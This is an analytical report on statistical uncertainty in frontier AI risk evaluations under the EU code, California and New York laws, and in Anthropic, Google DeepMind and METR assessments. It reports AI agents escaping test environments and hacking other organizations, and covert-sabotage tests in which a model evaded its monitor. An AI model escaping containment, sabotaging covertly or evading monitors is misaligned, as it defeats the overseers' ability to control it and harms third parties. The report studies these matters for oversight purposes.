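Appendix 3 of the safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (accurate results within the test), external validity (results that carry over to the real world) and reproducibility. Providers can show internal validity with large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, and repeated runs under different conditions. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real effect, such as a dangerous ability, of a given size.

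The code therefore mentions random error, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks do not. But these methods are only examples, and the code sets no minimum sample size or statistical power. A provider could run a test with a 50% chance of detecting a dangerous ability, report that power accurately, and leave the AI Office to decide whether it was good enough.

Under the EU code, testers eliciting a model's capabilities must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse it in the provider's risk scenarios, and must give the model tools like those it will have in use. Under the code, 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time for most evaluations. A provider that searches for qualified outside evaluators and can't find any must consider the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

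Providers must add a separate safety margin for measurement error in one situation, when they skip some duties, including outside evaluation, because a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's "within a negligible margin of error", and the safety margin must be wide enough to account for uncertainty.

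Those two allowances work in opposite directions. Suppose the reference model scores 60% and the new one 61%, on 500 questions each. Chance could easily explain the difference, so the scores look equal. But if the two results are independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true difference is about 6 points, so a cautious provider couldn't rule out a real increase in ability. The cautious reading fits the code's purpose better, because under the other reading a small, noisy test would make it easier for a more capable model to qualify.

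### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, order recalls, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent the two companies requests for information and was assessing their replies. The requests followed incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, and its sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. However, the Act exempts research, and *‘AI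 must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases.

These inquiries concern harm that has already happened, so they may not settle how large a safety margin a provider needs before a release. The AI Office could clarify this without rewriting the code, because signatories agree to interpret the safety chapter in line with its guidance. The experts who led the drafting urged the office to issue such guidance continually and suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years.

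### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York opened its registration portal for developers in November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists a third state law, Illinois SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

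The California and New York laws apply their main rules to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The disclosure rules in California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) are almost identical to those in New York's (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026).

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
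|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers | Description of the developer's approach | Description "in detail" |
| Risk assessment | Probability and severity of each risk | Summary of assessments and results | Summary of assessments and results |
| Safety margin | Required, with no set size | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
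| Overall risk | Must be acceptable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In both states, a developer's framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds, which don't have to be measurable. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

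Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability, which only has to be "material".

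The definition excludes information that is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model), so a developer can't use this exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same answers. This avoids the problem with Meta's "uniquely enable" test.

Neither law's disclosure rules mention uncertainty, confidence levels or error bars. A developer could report a result just inside its own limit without disclosing that the true rate might be well above that limit. Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a missing error bar might count as misleading in an extreme case. But the ban doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer could point out that most of the industry omits error bars.

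New York's rule for reporting serious incidents accounts for uncertainty. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that such an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until it is certain. California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states require faster reports when lives are in immediate danger.

Developers must also comply with their own frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties make a company's promises more credible, but they also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a breach of a vague promise is harder to prove.

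A legal requirement to report uncertainty would weaken that incentive, because a company could no longer avoid the subject by leaving it out of its framework. New York may be able to add such a requirement without a new law. The state office in charge of the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements that support safety and transparency. These could include a confidence limit for every test result that a developer compares with a threshold.

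## How developers have judged models close to a threshold

Neither the laws nor the company frameworks set the size of a safety margin, so each developer chooses one whenever it judges a model, usually without stating it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 records several of these choices. The company added safeguards for known biological and chemical weapons without deciding whether the model had crossed that threshold. It also decided that the model had not crossed the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. In October, Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about automated research for Gemini 4 Argon.

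### Known weapons: safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it and applies the matching protections, including classifiers that screen requests in real time and security against model theft. Likewise, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent that July, because neither company could rule out that its model needed them.

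The table lists the evidence on biological weapons for Mythos 5.1. The first three tests concern known weapons, the next two concern novel ones, and the last two apply to both.

| Evaluation | Size | Cut-off | Result | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | 2 tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | None in the text |
| Virology questions with images | Not given | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 | 95% interval |
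| Evading DNA screening | 10 pathogens | All 10 | 1 | 95% interval |
| RNA sequence design | 8 attempts, 57 people for comparison | 75th percentile of people | Above it | Spread of attempts |
| Predicting whether virus shells assemble | 8 attempts per condition | A specialized protein model | Above it | Spread of attempts |
| Experts' ratings of the model's help | One rating per expert | None | Median of 2 out of 4 in biology | Individual ratings |
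| Team exercise | 5 teams | None | No reliable difference | None |

A score of 0.81 against a cut-off of 0.80 means little without an uncertainty interval. Small changes to a test can shift a score as much as changes to the model. An update to Anthropic's software for the virology questions lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 0.59 to 0.55 and raised Claude Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. The company doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and they don't affect its decision because it applies the CB-1 safeguards to all these models.

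Treating the model as over the threshold makes sense when nobody can measure the threshold well and the safeguards already exist. The remaining risk then depends mostly on how often the safeguards fail. Anthropic calls that risk "low, but still not negligible" and gives no number.

### Novel weapons: expert opinion against test scores

Test scores and expert findings supported different conclusions about whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The model exceeded the first cut-off on both automated tests. In the RNA test, its average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of the human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best participant. Anthropic regards these tests as early indicators that can't establish on their own that a model has reached the threshold. Experts found that the model rarely had new ideas, made poor strategic choices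 and presented guesses as firm figures, and Anthropic decided on that basis that it fell short.

The experts' numerical ratings are weak evidence. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it 0. If the first two ratings were 3 out of 4, the average is 2 and the 95% interval extends 4.3 points either side of it, which is more than the length of the whole scale.

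The team exercise was also too small to show whether the model lets generalists match specialists. Five teams of biologists and AI experts had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not, and the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise think the model largely closed the gap. But even if both specialist teams had beaten all three others, that would happen by chance one time in ten, so no ranking of the five teams could have shown a difference at the usual 5% level.

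The experts' descriptions of specific mistakes are better evidence than their ratings, because a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten is a real obstacle even if few people noticed it. But many of the experts used an earlier version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the final version's, which would make the final model look less capable than it is, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 the wider biological safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, which go beyond those for weaker models. These safeguards work like a guard band, adding protection even though the company judged the model to be below the threshold.

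On a test for influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for Anthropic's higher risk tier. Anthropic went ahead with the release, calling the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and its targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but they don't show that the model is below the tier.

### Automated research and the opinions of staff

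Most of Anthropic's tests of automated research are now too easy for its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how the company dealt with this in its February 2026 risk report. The company judged Claude Opus 4.6 mainly by surveying 16 staff about whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Even if all 16 had answered no, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar staff who would answer yes would be 17%.

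METR (2026) judged in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the survey's size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR had found in earlier research that people rarely give calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

Staff experience was still the most important evidence in September. Anthropic's researchers had used Mythos 5.1 extensively and didn't think it was close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company also ran CoBench, a test in which a model diagnoses real engineering problems from Anthropic's past. Anthropic expects any model that could fully replace its staff to score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. But it also scored slightly lower than Opus 5, which staff found somewhat less useful. Anthropic thought the test might be at fault, so it gave more weight to staff impressions than to the score.

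Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, predicted that Anthropic's evaluations would be "vibes-based" and objected that the company decides for itself whether its argument is good. Daily use of a model can reveal weaknesses that tests miss, so the staff's views deserve weight. But outsiders can't check those views, and they have no error bars.

Developers can also survey staff about how much AI speeds up their work, but the answers are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic staff estimated in April that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company put the effect on overall progress below a factor of two. METR suspects that the staff overestimated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a true fourfold speed-up of labor very unlikely, but estimates that it would make progress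 1.75 times as fast. That corresponds to progress being proportional to productivity raised to the power of 0.4. If the power were 0.5, the same speed-up would double the rate of progress and reach the threshold.

### Building a capability index

To measure the rate of progress more directly, Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. According to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. In its standard form:

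expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Because each benchmark has its own value of D, the method can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

The estimate of C becomes less precise as scores approach 100%, where a large rise in capability barely changes the score. For a benchmark with a given number of items, the standard error of C is proportional to 1/√(s(1 − s)), where s is the expected score. This error is 3.6 times as large at a score of 98% as at 50%.

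Anthropic fixes the scale by setting Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130. Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Opus 5 scores 160.73 and Mythos 5 scores 159.46, and their intervals overlap almost completely with that of Mythos 5.1. All three intervals extend nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it, probably because the models are near the top of many benchmarks. The upper side matters more when crossing a threshold means that a model may be too capable to be safe.

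The intervals are probably too narrow. Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Any two of these recalculations share most of their benchmarks, so they differ less than two independent sets would. For a simple average, if f is the share of benchmarks kept:

spread of the recalculations / standard error = √((1 − f)/f)

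With f = 0.8, the spread is half the standard error. If the index behaves like an average, a 95% interval that accounted for choosing a new set of benchmarks would be about twice as wide, roughly 154 to 176.

### Estimating the slope

Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the index before a chosen date and another after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. The ratio depends heavily on the date chosen. When the company introduced the method for Mythos Preview in April 2026, setting the break at Opus 4.6 gave a slope of 15.7 points a year before the break and 67.4 after it, a ratio of about 4.3. But Anthropic had released the two models only two months apart. If each model's score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the slope between them would have a standard error of about 17 points a year, which is larger than the slope before the break.

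Comparing models within each recalculation would make the slope more precise, because errors that raise or lower both scores cancel. But it wouldn't show whether a high score reflects a lasting acceleration or a single jump. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that raised the trend line, and that later models had improved at the old rate.

A one-time jump can look like acceleration for some time. Anthropic's earlier trend, fitted to eight models, rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. In a year with one such jump, the index would gain 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the usual amount, even if the slope was the same before and after. Only results from later models can distinguish a jump from acceleration, so the index can confirm acceleration only after a delay. Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag and that it would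 have trouble measuring very recent acceleration.

### METR's estimate and Anthropic's verdict

In September, Anthropic said it saw no sustained doubling in its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. It described METR's outside testing as consistent with this view. METR had received scores on 212 benchmarks, interviewed one member of staff and tested the model for ten business days. METR thought that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said its work was not meant to verify whether the model met any particular threshold.

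By then METR had also begun a much closer review of Anthropic. It lasted eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and drew on about 15 interviews and internal data. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

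Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the interval. Including models from all developers reduced the ratio to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Considering all its evidence, METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

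If errors in the 1.9 follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is at least 2. Under the cost-based rule, a company that treats the threshold as uncrossed at those odds is acting as if a miss were at most 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. (Anthropic made its decision two months before METR published this estimate, and it had other evidence.)

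The result also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused, which METR guesses is about 80%. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would give a ratio of 1.72. That would fail a test that requires AI itself to double the rate, as the system card's wording suggests. Anthropic's policy is less strict and requires only a plausible link to automation.

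The company's public statement was also more confident than its private one, as Brinsa (2026) shows in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That seems right, because readers of the public version couldn't tell how close to 2 the company thought it was.

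Outsiders can't redo most of this work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not carry over to more complex work.

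In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then declared the threshold met in the November filing that Zinner quotes. The judgment changed within about two months, although the index had never clearly placed the company on either side of the threshold.

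### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

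A steady slope can be stronger evidence than a ratio of 1.9. If Google's estimate were exactly 1 and had the same relative uncertainty as METR's, its 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.5, well below a doubling. The strength of Google's evidence therefore depends heavily on how it treated Argon's high score. Anthropic and Google each had a model above the trend and explained it without assuming a lasting acceleration. Later models will be the best test of both explanations.

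In an interview published in November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The index could still be steady if progress would have slowed without that help.

Doublings can also have causes other than automated research. On its public index, Epoch AI finds that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, about 2.3 times the 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Testing on left-out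 data guards well against mistaking noise for acceleration, but it can't identify the cause of a real acceleration.

### Task lengths near the top of the scale

METR's best-known measure of capability is the length of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. If the model solves nearly all the tasks, that point lies beyond most of the data, and the estimate depends on a few failures.

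Suppose a suite has 31 tasks that each take a person 12 hours, and a model's odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. The estimated task length at which the model succeeds half the time is then 12 hours multiplied by the number of tasks it solved and divided by the number it failed.

| Tasks solved out of 31 | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| 15 | 11 hours |
| 17 | 15 hours |
| 28 | 112 hours |
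| 30 | 360 hours |
| 31 | No finite estimate |

Solving two more tasks raises the estimate by about 30% in the middle of the scale but more than triples it near the top. A single task with a faulty grader could have a similar effect.

The newsletter Natural 20 reports an estimated task length of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval reaching up to 98 hours, nearly seven times as long. If task lengths double every four months, as the newsletter estimates, that gap represents about 11 months of progress. A measure with that much uncertainty can't detect a recent doubling in the rate of progress.

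METR had already added harder tasks in January, increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Models kept improving, and by November METR was reporting that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Longer tasks would help, but each one takes a skilled person days to complete, so METR can't add many quickly.

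### Intervals in the overall risk statement

The biology and automated-research sections of the Mythos 5.1 system card discuss nine evaluations in detail, counting the capability index. They describe 95% intervals for the virology questions, the DNA screening test and the index. For three others, they show individual ratings or the spread of repeated attempts. The text gives none of these for the long virology tasks, the team exercise or CoBench.

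Anthropic's overall statements of risk are in words and do not reflect any of these intervals. It comes closest to including uncertainty in its August rating of "low" for misalignment, which it chose even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Choosing the higher rating works as a safety margin, but the company gives no rule for when uncertainty is large enough to justify one.

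Ratings in words can also hide small changes in the evidence. In September, Anthropic judged that its alignment assessment was somewhat weaker evidence for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. Anthropic left its overall claim unchanged because several other lines of evidence supported it. Suppose the assessment put the chance of severe hidden misalignment at 10% for Mythos 5 and 15% for Mythos 5.1. If the lines of evidence are independent, the combined odds of misalignment rise by about 59%, and the rating could still be "very unlikely".

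Changes in safeguards make the comparison harder. In one test of covert sabotage, Mythos 5.1 avoided detection 22% of the time when it answered without extended reasoning, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview. With extended reasoning, the rate for Mythos 5.1 was 13.9%. Mythos 5.1 also faced a stronger monitor, so the rates reflect both the model and the monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining its current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at release. Its summary gives no uncertainty intervals for these rates. If each model had made 100 attempts, the gap between 22% and 15% would have a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, too large to tell whether the risk had gone up.
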